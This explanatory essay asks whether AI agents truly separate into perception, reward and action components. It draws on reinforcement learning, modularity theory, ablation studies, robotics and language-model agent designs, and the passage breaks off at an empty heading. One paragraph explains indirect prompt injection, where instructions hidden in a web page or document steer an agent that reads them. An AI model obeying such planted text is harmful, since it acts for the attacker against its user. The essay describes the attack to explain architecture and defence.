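# Whether the division of AI systems into perception, reward and action components reflects real structure

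## What the question is and what would count as a real component

An AI agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. Diagrams of agents usually split this work among several boxes, most often one for perception, one for reward or value, and one for action. Engineers use the boxes to divide labour and explain designs. But many agents today run on neural networks, whose behaviour comes from a very large number of connection strengths (weights) that training adjusts gradually. Training doesn't guarantee that the finished network keeps perception, value and action separate. This matters to anyone who hopes to inspect an agent's goals, or to change them without affecting its other abilities, because that hope assumes the goals are in a particular part of the agent.

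### An agent and its labels

The simplest agent diagram has two boxes, one for the agent and one for its environment. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter in Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, uses this diagram. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical scores. At each step, the agent receives a description of the current state and a reward, and sends back an action. The *reward* is the number that scores an outcome during training. In the chapter's chess example, the reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end.

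Now open the agent's box. Imagine a game in which a character walks around a grid, picks up coins (+1 each) and tries not to fall into holes (−5, and the game ends). The designers of the network that plays it have labelled three parts:

```
                      +--> policy head --> move
screen --> encoder ---+
                      +--> value head  --> expected reward
```

The encoder turns the picture on the screen into a list of 256 numbers. This list is a *representation*, or hidden state, which is the pattern of activity a layer produces for a given input. The policy head takes the list as input and gives each of four moves a probability. This head implements the agent's *policy*, the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. If there is a hole directly to the left, a good policy gives the left move a probability near zero. The value head takes the same list and estimates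 *value*, the total reward expected from a given situation onward, as a single number. If three coins are within easy reach and there are no holes nearby, a good estimate is close to 3.

Reward and value are easy to confuse. The game program computes the reward, outside the network, and the network may never receive it during play. The value estimate is the network's forecast of rewards to come. Training links the two through the *temporal-difference error*, the change in expected reward from one step to the next, counting whatever reward arrived in between:

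$$\delta = r + V_{\text{next}} - V_{\text{now}}$$

Suppose the estimate was 3.0, the character picks up a coin worth 1 point, and the new estimate is 2.5. Then δ = 1 + 2.5 − 3.0 = 0.5. The step went half a point better than estimated, so the training procedure raises the earlier estimate and makes the move more likely next time. Many systems also discount later rewards. Engineers call the part trained to choose actions the *actor* and the part trained to estimate value the *critic*.

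### Four claims behind one label

A *component* is any part that a diagram or design document names, whatever that part does. Calling the value head a component in this sense implies little about it. But when a part has a label, people tend to assume that it also has its own wiring, its own information, and its own causal role. Even in the coin game, a part can have some of these properties without the others.

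The wiring claim is true, because the two heads have separate weights and no connection runs from one to the other. A network with dense connections within groups of neurons and sparse connections between the groups has *structural modularity*. Designers can take this further with a *mixture of experts*, a network that sends each input token (a word or a piece of one) through a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. Every expert has its own wiring by design, but what each one does is a separate question. Expert 12 might handle arithmetic, French, or an assortment that nobody could name.

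The information claim is false. The value head's only input is the encoder's 256 numbers, so any information it extracts about the screen is already in those numbers, which the policy head also receives.

The value head's causal role changes once training ends. During training it matters a great deal, because its forecasts enter the temporal-difference error and so affect the other weights. After training, deleting the value head would not change how the character walks, because the policy head alone picks the moves.

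A component is also a *functional unit* if the causal claim is true of it, meaning that it is a part of a trained network that does one job the rest does not do. Only interventions can establish that. A network has *functional modularity* when different jobs depend on separable parts of it, whether or not the wiring is separate.

The separable parts need not be groups of neurons. Suppose two neurons have activities *a* and *b*, and the value estimate depends on *a* + *b* while the choice between left and right depends on *a* − *b*. Both neurons serve both jobs, but adding 1 to each activity raises the sum by 2 and leaves the difference unchanged, so the value estimate changes and the choice does not. The two jobs use different *subspaces*, which are sets of directions in a representation that may cut across many neurons. A search for clusters of neurons would miss this separation.

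### Two older definitions of a module

The economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon made the structural idea precise in 1962. He called a system *nearly decomposable* if interactions within its parts are strong and interactions between them are weak but not negligible. His example was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and poorly insulated partitions between the cubicles in each room. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, each room settles at its own temperature after some hours, and the whole building reaches a uniform temperature after several days.

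Let $r_{ij}$ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* per degree of difference. If the cubicles are listed room by room, the large entries in the matrix of these rates fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is below some small bound ε. Each room then behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run it depends on them only in an aggregate way, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building.

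The definition also applies to networks if we replace cubicles with neurons and heat with signals, but there are two complications. Somebody has to choose ε, so near-decomposability is a matter of degree. Weights are also a poor measure of influence, because two strong connections can cancel each other on every input the network receives. Two groups of neurons would then seem entangled, judging by the weights, even though they operate independently.

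Fodor, a philosopher of mind, set a much stricter standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) describes the nine features he listed in 1983: a module handles a restricted domain, operates automatically, keeps its intermediate steps from the rest of the mind, works fast, is informationally encapsulated, gives shallow outputs, has fixed neural circuitry, breaks down in characteristic ways, and develops on a characteristic schedule. A system counts as a module if it has most of these features to an appreciable degree, and encapsulation matters most. An encapsulated system can use only its inputs and its own store of information. The usual example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The lines still look unequal after the viewer measures them, so the process that estimates length does not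 use what the viewer knows.

By this standard the coin game's encoder is encapsulated during play. No connections run back into it from the heads, so the same screen always gives the same 256 numbers. It is not encapsulated during training, because errors from both heads adjust its weights, and it may come to register holes in fine detail and the background hardly at all. Research on people has found something similar. Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer illusion varies with culture and age, and adults in some hunter-gatherer groups of the Kalahari are nearly immune, which suggests that childhood experience shapes a process that an adult's knowledge cannot correct.

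Critics doubt that even perception is encapsulated. Viewers who see one flash and hear two beeps report two flashes, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, no single specialised system plausibly handles both vision and hearing. Fodor claimed encapsulation only for input systems such as vision and language. He thought the systems for forming beliefs and for practical reasoning were not modular, though later theorists such as Sperber and Carruthers extended modularity to them. If Fodor's view carried over to artificial agents, perception could be a real component, but value and action could not.

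### Ablation and double dissociation

*Ablation* means switching off or replacing part of a network's activity to see what fails. An experimenter might set a group of neurons to zero, or to their average activity, and run the game again. Neuropsychologists have long reasoned in the same way from brain damage caused by strokes and surgery. Davies, in *Double Dissociation*, separates two questions that such damage raises about a brain area: whether it is involved in a job while other areas are not, and whether it is involved in that job and no other. An area is a functional unit only if the answer to both is yes.

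Suppose an experimenter separately ablates two equal-sized groups of neurons in the coin game's encoder and measures how many percentage points of accuracy each ablation removes. The figures are invented.

| Ablated group | Picking the best move | Predicting whether the character survives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 41 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 38 |

The top row alone would be weak evidence. Hans-Lukas Teuber, the psychologist whose 1955 paper is Davies's starting point, recognized that damage which harms one ability and spares another may only show that the harmed ability is more vulnerable. If ablating group B had lowered performance by 44 and 5 points, the sensible reading would be that picking moves is fragile and suffers from damage anywhere. The actual bottom row rules that out by completing a *double dissociation*, in which damage to A impairs one job and spares the other, and damage to B does the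 reverse.

A weaker pattern can be mistaken for this one. Suppose light damage lowers the score on moves by 10 points and on survival by 20, while heavy damage lowers them by 60 and 40. The worse-hit job differs between the two cases, which looks like a double dissociation. But heavy damage did more harm to both jobs, and a single resource that the jobs draw on at different rates would give the same numbers. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, calls this a resource artefact. To rule it out, the comparison has to reverse down the columns as well as along the rows, as it does in the table above.

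Even a perfect double dissociation leaves open how much of the system is separate. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater imagines one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another with the reverse pattern. This doesn't show that people have separate systems for digesting prawns and peanuts, since the same digestive tract handles both, apart from some small chemical difference. Similarly, in the coin game, removing the policy head makes moves fail completely and removing the value head makes forecasts fail completely, but both heads rely on the same encoder, which does nearly all the computation. Chater adds a case in which two tasks use all the same parts but differ in which injuries people can work around. A person with an injured right hand can still pick fruit with the left but cannot write on a blackboard, while a person with injured legs can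 write sitting down but cannot pick fruit.

The separation may also be real but mislabeled. *Commentary on Thomas* describes a network that Plaut trained in 1995 to map written words to meanings and then damaged. Cutting the feed-forward connections impaired performance more on abstract words, while cutting the recurrent connections, which feed activity back into the network, impaired it more on concrete words. The network had no module for abstract words. Concrete words benefited more from the recurrent connections because they had more semantic features. An experimenter could distinguish an explanation based on abstractness from one based on the number of features by testing an abstract word with unusually many features.

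Researchers disagree about how often distributed networks produce such patterns. Bullinaria and Chater concluded in 1995 that damage to a network without modules produces only single dissociations, provided the network is large enough; in very small networks, individual neurons act as modules. Bullinaria later defended that conclusion but allowed an exception, that general damage to a network without modules can produce a strong double dissociation between frequent irregular items and rare regular ones. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* reports a case study in which the researchers systematically damaged a simple electrical system, and argues that even in a modular system, double dissociations typically do not reveal the modules.

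Davies reasonably concludes that a double dissociation supports separate modules as the best available explanation but never proves them. The inference also assumes that damage only subtracts from a system and does not cause the rest to reorganise. Experimenters on neural networks can satisfy this assumption more easily than neurologists because they can freeze the weights before they ablate anything. A second assumption is that all healthy individuals share one architecture. Two training runs of the same network may not produce the same one, which experimenters can check by repeating the ablation on several trained copies.

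### Why a probe is not enough

Many claims about what a network contains rest on probes, which are easier to use than ablation. A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a quantity from a network's representation. For the coin game, a researcher could record the encoder's 256 numbers on ten thousand screens, count the coins the character went on to collect after each one, and fit a weighted sum of the numbers to that count. If the weighted sum also predicts well on new screens, the quantity is decodable, but it may still play no part in the agent's choices. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a representation can contain information left over from earlier processing that later computation never uses.

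In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) describe a network in this condition. They trained a vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes on a grid until it made no errors. This kind of network cuts an image into patches and keeps a list of numbers (a token) for each patch, plus one summary token for the whole image. They then compared probes with *activation patching*, a form of ablation in which the experimenter replaces part of the network's activity on one image with the corresponding activity from another. If the network's answer moves towards the answer for the second image, the replaced part influences the output.

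In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from a single object's token with over 90% accuracy, but patching that token did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from object tokens, yet moving one from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. A probe could already read the count from the summary token in the middle layers, but that token influenced the answer only in the last layers. The study used one small network on artificial images, with 20 pairs of images for the patching, and Huang and Chang call their account of the mechanism preliminary. Still, one example is enough to show that a network doesn't necessarily use information where a probe can read it.

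The obvious remedy is to delete what the probe found and see whether performance drops. Elazar and colleagues did this for language models in 2021, using a method they called amnesic probing. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), they found that a probe's performance does not correlate with how much the property matters to the task. Their method includes a control that any ablation should have, which is to remove the same number of randomly chosen directions and see how much damage that does. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites later work that also requires the deletion to remove the target property completely and leave unrelated information intact.

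Information is hard to remove completely from a representation because it can be stored in more than one place. Suppose that the first number in a representation equals the value of the situation, and the second equals the value plus the number of holes nearby. A probe for value will use the first number. If that number is deleted, a new probe can still get a fair estimate from the second, and perhaps the rest of the network can too. A researcher who sees no drop in performance will then wrongly conclude that the network did not need the information, just as one who relies on a probe alone may identify a component that the network does not use. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that, in real models, deleting the single direction that a probe finds does not remove the quantity. Under a corrected measurement, two pretrained models lost 0.71 and 0.89 of their relative accuracy, compared with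 less than 0.03 for random subspaces of matching size.

### Three answers and a test between them

If the components are real units, ablating whatever the value estimate depends on should spoil the network's forecasts but leave its recognition of coins and holes intact. A new training run should also produce the same division, and if the designers double the value of coins, retraining only the part that handles value should be enough.

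The sceptical alternative is that the components are conventions, like time zone lines on a map. The boundary between the agent and its environment is already partly conventional. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* usually places the computation of reward outside the agent, even though animals presumably compute rewards inside their own bodies, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. The chapter also describes how a driver's actions can be defined at the pedals and steering wheel, where the tyres meet the road, in the muscles, or as choices of destination, depending on the purpose. If the divisions inside the agent are equally conventional, then ablating a network along the designers' divisions should give no cleaner results than ablating it along random divisions of the same size.

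Many researchers would say that separation is a matter of degree and depends on the level of description. Near-decomposability allows for degrees. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) borrow a scheme of levels from the neuroscientist David Marr and illustrate it with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it might add decimal digits from the right and carry. At the implementation level, it has gears or silicon. Carrying can be a real step of the algorithm even if no single gear does only the carrying. Similarly, an agent might forecast reward as a distinct step using neurons that also help to choose the move. If these researchers are right, we should expect partial separation, where damage to one function somewhat impairs the other, and the amount of spillover varies across layers, tasks and networks. But this view can fit any result unless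 its defenders specify the level and the amount of spillover before they look.

One test can distinguish these answers. A division is more than a convention if it correctly predicts how the system responds to an intervention, and its designers did not build in that response. Deleting the value head and finding that the character walks as before does not count, because that result follows from the designers' wiring. The designers did not arrange the inside of the shared encoder, so an intervention there can test the division. Suppose someone finds the subspace on which the survival forecast depends and removes it completely. If the character still steers around holes as well as before, the division between value and action has correctly predicted something that training could have made false. If the character starts falling in, the division was in the wrong place or did not exist. Removing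 a random subspace of the same size shows how much of the harm any removal would have caused. A division can pass this test even if nobody has drawn it, and a diagram that fails may still be a sensible way to split work among engineers.

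## Where the three-part division comes from and what engineers use it for

Reinforcement learning, robotics and research on language-model agents each have their own agent diagram. The diagrams have different components and differ most on reward, which is outside the agent in some, inside it in others, and absent from many.

### Reward outside the agent

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. The environment therefore includes not only reward but also a robot's motors, joints and sensors, or a person's muscles and eyes. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, but the agent may still know exactly how the environment computes its rewards.

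One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its control system has components for interpreting sensor readings, for navigating, and for moving the arm and gripper. Another part, the reinforcement learning agent, makes the high-level decisions. It receives one fact, whether the battery is high or low, and chooses between searching for cans, waiting for someone to bring one and, if the battery is low, going back to recharge. The robot's perception and action components are therefore part of the agent's environment.

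The robot earns +1 for each can and −3 each time its battery runs out and somebody has to rescue it. If β is the probability that a search on a low battery ends without a rescue, and $r_{\text{search}}$ is the number of cans such a search yields on average, the expected immediate reward is

$$\beta\, r_{\text{search}} - 3(1-\beta)$$

Suppose β is 0.9 and a search yields two cans. Searching is then worth 1.5, which is better than waiting if waiting yields one can. If the engineers raise the penalty for a rescue from 3 to 30, the same search is worth −1.2, which is worse than waiting. (A full calculation would also count later rewards.) The engineers have changed what the robot should do without changing its sensors or its arm, which is a good reason to treat reward as a separate component during design.

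The chapter's mathematics does not start from a separate reward box, however. It describes the environment with a single function, $p(s', r \mid s, a)$, which is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to the next state *s′* and the reward *r* together. The expected reward comes from averaging over that function:

$$r(s,a) = \sum_r r \sum_{s'} p(s', r \mid s, a)$$

Sutton and Barto's lecture slides, *Reinforcement Learning*, describe an animal or robot as many agents along with other components, so the agent in the diagram is not meant to represent a whole creature. The diagram also does not show what is inside any one agent.

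### Sense, plan, act

The inner boxes come largely from robotics. In the late 1960s, engineers at the Stanford Research Institute built Shakey, a wheeled robot. One set of its programs turned camera images into a description of the room, another searched for a sequence of steps that would reach a goal, and a third carried out the steps. Such designs are called sense-plan-act. The boxes matched actual parts of the software, so a programmer could rewrite the planner's code.

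Designs of this kind are still in use. In *Neural Brain*, a survey of agents with physical bodies, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025) contrast modular pipelines of perception, cognition and action with end-to-end reinforcement learning, which trains one system to go from sensor readings to movements. They find both promising but limited in adaptability, integration and energy efficiency. They also say that researchers and companies have not agreed on which functions a robot's artificial brain should include or what architecture it should have.

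### Reward inside the agent

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) puts the scoring of outcomes inside the agent. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed six modules: a configurator, perception, a world model, a cost module, an actor and a short-term memory.

Suppose a kitchen robot built to this plan has to move a pan. The configurator adjusts the other modules for the task, and perception estimates the current state of the kitchen. The actor proposes a sequence of movements, and the world model predicts the states that would follow. The cost module gives those states a single number, called energy, which measures the robot's discomfort. One part of the energy is the *intrinsic cost*, the immediate discomfort from things such as heat damage, and designers fix its formula in advance. The other part comes from the critic, which is trainable and forecasts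 future intrinsic costs from records in the short-term memory.

LeCun assumes that all the modules are differentiable, which means the agent can calculate how a small change in a module's input would change its output. The actor can therefore work backwards from the energy to find which changes to the plan would lower it, and revise the plan. It then carries out the first movement or the first few, and the cycle starts again.

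Deleting the cost module would leave the actor with nothing to minimise, so the module keeps its causal role after training, unlike the value head in the coin game. But the designers wired in that role, so it is no evidence of how training would organise the other modules.

Those modules are also less separate than their boxes suggest. The same backward calculation that improves a plan can adjust the weights of perception, the world model and the actor, and the configurator can change what a module does from one task to the next. Even the intrinsic cost, which LeCun calls immutable, gets its input from perception or from the world model's predictions. If the designers wire it to rise when the twelfth number in perception's output exceeds 0.8, because that number tracks nearby heat, further training could move the information about heat to other numbers. The robot would then no longer avoid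 the stove, even though the cost module's wiring had not changed. The designers could freeze the way perception computes the twelfth number, but then training could not improve that estimate of heat.

LeCun describes his paper as a position paper rather than a traditional technical or scholarly one. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists details he had yet to define, including exactly how to train the critic, how to build and train the configurator, and how to use the short-term memory. The proposal describes how an agent could be built but doesn't provide a trained six-module agent for ablation tests.

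### Brain, perception and action

Surveys of agents built on large language models mostly don't include reward as a component. *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides an agent into brain, perception and action. The brain, which is mainly a language model, stores knowledge and memories, reasons, plans and makes decisions. Perception extends the agent's input from text to images, sound and other signals, and action covers text output, tool use and physical movement. The brain therefore contains almost everything that makes the agent intelligent.

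Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, write the agent as a tuple, which is an ordered list of its parts. They do so twice, with different parts:

$$\mathcal{A} = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{O}, \mathcal{M}, \mathcal{T}, \pi \rangle \qquad\qquad A = \langle \Phi, M, T, P \rangle$$

The first list holds the possible states of the surrounding world, observations, memories, actions, tools and the policy π. The second holds perception Φ, memory, actions, tools and "profiling" *P*, the identity that a developer gives the agent. The second list omits the states of the world, and neither list includes reward. The paper's abstract divides agents into perception, brain, planning, action, tool use and collaboration, whereas the taxonomy in the body has learning, environments and evaluation among its six headings. These differences are not mistakes if the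 lists are ways to organise a large literature, but the lists vary too much to all be inventories of a mechanism's parts.

Some surveys match the components of AI agents with parts of the brain. *Brain-inspired AI Agent* (Yu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) pairs ten agent modules with cortical areas and other brain structures. For example, it pairs perception with the primary visual and auditory cortices, and action with the primary motor cortex. It lists the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex beside decision-making, reasoning and optimisation, so the match is not one to one. Yu and colleagues say that the usual sequence of perception, planning, decision and action imitates human cognition only at a macro level, without going into how the brain works.

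| Source | Parts | Place of reward |
|---|---|---|
| *Finite Markov Decision Processes* | agent, environment | in the environment |
| LeCun | configurator, perception, world model, cost, actor, short-term memory | in the cost module, inside the agent |
| Xi and colleagues | brain, perception, action | no part of its own |
| Arunkumar and colleagues (second tuple) | perception, memory, actions and tools, profiling | no part of its own |
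| Liu and colleagues | sensing, function, memory, hardware and software | no part of its own |
| Yu and colleagues | ten modules, including perception, planning, action and emotion | no part of its own |

### Layers that run from sensing to acting

In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks showed that a robot can work without these separate components. According to LibreTexts' *Horizontal Layers of Control*, he saw the traditional design as a series of vertical layers that separate perception from action. His own design, the subsumption architecture, replaced them with horizontal layers that each connect the two directly.

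```
Sense-plan-act
sensors --> perception --> model --> planning --> control --> motors

Subsumption
sensors --> explore -------> motors
sensors --> wander --------> motors
sensors --> avoid objects -> motors
```

Brooks built the bottom layer first and tested it until the robot could avoid obstacles. He then added a layer for wandering and another for exploring. A higher layer could override signals in a lower one, but the lower layer kept running, so the robot still avoided obstacles if the exploring layer failed.

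If the top layer of such a robot were removed, it would stop exploring but still avoid obstacles. Removing any single layer would not eliminate perception while leaving action intact, because every layer does some of both. The robot has real functional units, but someone looking for separate perception, planning and action units would miss them. This is good evidence that the task of moving around does not require the traditional division. It does not show what structure training would produce, since Brooks arranged the layers himself.

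Some people take Brooks's robots to show that intelligence doesn't need internal representations of the world. Müller (2007) disagrees in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, arguing that the robots have as much or as little representation as traditional AI and that Brooks's distinctive step was to reject central control. On this reading, Brooks's design still includes perception but spreads it across the layers.

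A creature whose senses suit its surroundings can do a lot without concepts, but some harder kinds of perception, learning and control either need concepts or are much simpler with them. If exploring, fetching and explaining all require an agent to recognise doors, a shared door detector saves work, and it also reintroduces something like a separate perception component. So the best way to divide an agent into components may depend on how much its tasks have in common.

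### Hurley's objection to the sandwich

The philosopher Susan Hurley criticised the same picture in the study of minds. According to the Brains Blog, she called it the "classical sandwich", with cognition as the filling between perception and action. Writers often give cognition little definition of its own. For instance, Nanay's *Perception, cognition, action* uses "cognition" as a placeholder for whatever happens between the other two.

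Hurley rejected two assumptions. One is that causation runs mainly in one direction, from perception through thought to action. The other is that perception and action are only means to each other, as when someone looks in order to reach, or turns their head in order to see. A theory can reject either assumption and keep the other. Ecological theories of perception, for example, accept that causation runs in both directions but still treat perception and action as means to each other.

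Some of her evidence concerns people in whom the usual relation between sensory input and movement has changed. *Hurley's Transcendental Enactivism*, a reconstruction of her view, describes a person with a paralysed eye who sees movement. The proposed explanation is that the brain interprets the image using a copy of its own command to the eye muscles. Normally the command would move the eye and the image would shift. Because the paralysed eye stays still, the image does not shift, and the scene seems to move. The same input thus produces different experiences depending on the command the brain has sent to the muscles.

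Another case is Ian Waterman, who lost the bodily feedback that normally guides movement and recovered deliberate control by learning to use vision instead. Hurley argues that his movements became intentional actions again once visual input took over the role of bodily feedback. The movements could be the same as before, so the output alone would not reveal the difference.

These cases are evidence against a strict one-way pipeline in people, but they do not prove that perception and action are one thing. Hurley distinguished two levels. At the level of mechanisms, inputs and outputs influence each other in loops. At the level of the whole person, she held that nobody could be a perceiver without also being an agent, or an agent without also being a perceiver. She warned against assuming that features of one level carry over to the other, and defended the claim about persons with a separate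 argument about what unites a conscious point of view. That argument concerns conscious perceivers, so it does not transfer easily to a coin-collecting network.

The argument about mechanisms transfers better, though it applies to some artificial agents more than to others. The coin game's encoder doesn't receive the chosen move, so an action affects perception only by changing the next screen. In the control loop that Arunkumar and colleagues describe, the agent's previous reasoning and the feedback from its last action both enter the memory that guides its next step. Keeping both out of that memory while holding the new observation fixed would show how much the agent's interpretation of its input depends on what it has just done.

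### The case for building separate parts

Engineers can accept much of this and still want separate components. In *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, Salatiello (2026) argues that modularity should be a core design principle for AI. He draws on six operations that Baldwin and Clark identified in 1999 as the advantages of modular design. Splitting breaks a problem into smaller ones, substituting replaces a module with a better version, augmenting adds a module, excluding removes one, and porting reuses one in another system. Inverting produces better design rules, so that a system uses its modules more efficiently.

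A robotics team can test a camera system on labelled photographs before the arm exists, replace it when a better one appears, and install the old one in a cheaper robot. When the robot drops a cup, the team can check whether the camera system reported the wrong position for the cup or the gripper closed too late.

Parts are harder to replace when they are neural networks, even if a diagram shows them as separate boxes. In ordinary software, an interface document specifies what each number means, but in the coin game, training determines what the encoder's 256 numbers mean. Suppose number 40 indicates a hole to the left. A new encoder might detect holes more accurately and also output 256 numbers, but with number 40 now tracking the colour of the floor. The character would then play worse with the old policy head, and the team would have to retrain the head or force the new encoder to keep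 the old meanings.

Salatiello also bases his case on energy efficiency and the No Free Lunch Theorem. He cites an estimate of 1,287 megawatt-hours for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and 3.15 megawatt-hours for running a 20-watt brain for 18 years. This roughly 400-fold difference shows that something about brains makes them use far less energy, but brains differ from language models in many ways besides modularity. The theorem implies that no learning method is best across all possible problems, and Salatiello concludes that AI should have modules specialised for particular problems. But the theorem averages over every possible problem, while real tasks share much structure that a single network might exploit, so the theorem alone gives no reason to prefer three modules to one.

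His formal definition leaves a gap of the same kind. A model *f* is modular if someone can rewrite it as

$$f(x) = \phi\big(m_1(x), m_2(x), \ldots, m_M(x)\big)$$

where each $m_i$ is a module and φ combines their outputs. Taken alone, this admits every network. Let $m_1$ be the whole network and let φ pass on its output unchanged. The definition only does some work once we add the properties that Salatiello attributes to typical modules, which are specialisation, sparse interaction and considerable autonomy. Whether a trained network has those properties is a matter for experiment, and an argument that engineers should build networks that way cannot settle it.

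The case for modules also doesn't favour dividing a system into perception, reward and action. Brooks's layers can be tested and extended too. In *Modularity and Specialized Learning*, a re-examination of behaviour-based AI, Bryson values modules because each can have a representation suited to one learning task, with specialised perception to inform it. That reasoning favours many small perceptual systems over one large perception component.

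### Which boxes are separate in a language-model agent

For example, a developer might give a bug report to an agent that repairs software. A controlling program puts the report and some files into a language model's prompt. The model writes a plan and then a command. A separate tool runs the command, and the controlling program adds the result to the next prompt. The table shows how engineers usually implement the boxes in such a system.

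| Box | Usual implementation | Separate from the language model? |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting text | code that copies files or web pages into the prompt | yes, though the model interprets the text |
| Seeing a screen | an image encoder connected to the language model | partly, since it has its own weights but may share training |
| Long-term memory | a database with a search program | yes |
| Planning | the language model with instructions to plan | usually not |
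| Choosing an action | the language model, with the plan in its prompt | usually not |
| Reviewing the work | the same model with another prompt, or a second model | depends on the product |
| Running the action | a command line, browser or other tool | yes |
| Limiting actions | rules in the controlling program | yes |

Arunkumar and colleagues make the overlap explicit. If $O_t$ is the current observation and $M_t$ the memory, the agent produces a plan $Z_t$ and then an action $A_t$:

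$$Z_t \sim P_\theta(Z_t \mid M_t, O_t) \qquad\qquad A_t \sim \pi_\theta(A_t \mid Z_t, M_t)$$

The symbol θ stands for the language model's weights and is the same in both formulas, so the planner and the actor are two uses of one network. A developer can rewrite the planning prompt without changing the action prompt. But if the developer trains the model further to make better plans, θ changes for both roles, and the model may choose different actions even when the plan is the same. Giving each role its own copy of the model would avoid this, but the developer would then have to store and maintain several models.

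Roles such as programmer and tester often work the same way. A developer assigns them through system prompts, which are standing instructions the model receives before the task. The roles may be useful, and the prompts might lead the model to use different internal parts for each, but the labels aren't evidence that it does.

The outer boxes matter most for safety and debugging. Arunkumar and colleagues describe a shift towards programs that control the model, in which developers specify the permitted steps and the model makes local decisions. A rule that blocks file deletion works whatever the model writes, as long as the program checks every command against it. Developers can test the rule without understanding the model.

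The inner boundaries are much weaker, as *indirect prompt injection* shows. An attacker hides an instruction in a web page or document, and the model follows it when the agent reads the page. The diagram treats the page as part of perception, so it should only inform the agent. But the model receives the page and the user's request as text in the same prompt, so text in the page can determine what the agent does.

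### What training for action does to a robot's vision

Many recent robots use vision-language-action models. Engineers start with a network trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. They hope the robot will handle objects that appear in the web data but not in the recordings. This only works if the network retains enough of what it learned from the web.

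Brohan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *RT-2* (2023). Their model outputs each movement as a short string of tokens, just as it outputs words, so the same weights handle seeing, reading and acting, and there is no separate action network. After training on web data, one version was trained on robot data alone and another on a mixture of robot data and the original web data. They then tested both versions on tasks with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings.

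| Size and training | Average success on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|
| 5 billion weights, no web training | 9% |
| 5 billion weights, then robot data only | 42% |
| 5 billion weights, then robot and web data | 44% |
| 55 billion weights, then robot data only | 52% |
| 55 billion weights, then robot and web data | 63% |

The web training clearly helps, and keeping web data in the mixture adds 11 points in the larger model. The natural explanation is that training on action alone makes the network lose some of what it had learned about images and words. The 2-point gain in the smaller model is too small to support a strong conclusion. The test measures the robot's success, not its perception, so it cannot show where in the network the loss occurred.

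Other designs attach an action network, often called an action expert, that reads the vision-language network's representations and produces smooth motor commands. These designs look much more like separate perception and action components. Yet in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Driess and colleagues found that simply attaching an action expert slows training and harms the transfer of web knowledge. The action expert starts with random weights, and its errors change the vision-language network during training.

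Freezing the vision-language network would prevent that, but it performs poorly because the network was never trained to represent what a robot needs for precise movement. Driess and colleagues instead block the action expert's errors from flowing back into the vision-language network. They train that network to predict simplified, token-based versions of the robot's actions, and also train it on general image and language data. Their design separates vision from action more strictly than a plain design does, but the perceptual part still learns from action through the token predictions.

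### The reward box after training

Reward is the box most likely to be missing from the finished product. A common way to train a language model begins with people comparing pairs of answers. Engineers use the comparisons to train a *reward model*, a network that gives each answer a score. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the reward model estimates the probability that a person prefers A as

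$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 points gives about 0.88. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. Often a critic also estimates the expected score, so that the program can reward answers that score higher than expected. When training ends, the company usually deploys the language model without the reward model or the critic.

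Some training runs have no such networks. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its reasoning model R1-Zero in 2025 with rules that checked whether an answer was correct and properly formatted. Instead of using a critic, the training program compared each answer's score with the average for several answers to the same question. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, so the program makes the first and last more likely and the other two less likely. A diagram of this training still has a reward box, which stands for a few lines of checking code.

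In some systems, however, the scoring part still affects behaviour after training, as it would in LeCun's design. Some generate several answers and use a reward model to pick the best, and game programs such as AlphaZero use a value estimate while they search for a move. By contrast, actor-critic agents, which researchers have also built with separate networks for the actor and the critic, usually choose their actions without the critic after training.

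For most deployed language models, the reward component describes how engineers trained the system. Training may have left something inside the model that does a similar job, but the absence of the reward model neither supports nor rules that out. Someone who has only the finished model must look for it in the network's activity or infer it from behaviour, and more than one combination of goals and planning can explain the same behaviour.

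## What can be proved about splitting behaviour into reward and planning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that knowing exactly what an agent does in every situation doesn't determine how to split its behaviour into what it is trying to get and how it tries to get it. They were writing about machines that learn people's preferences by watching them, but their central proof applies to any policy.

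### Every reward fits every policy

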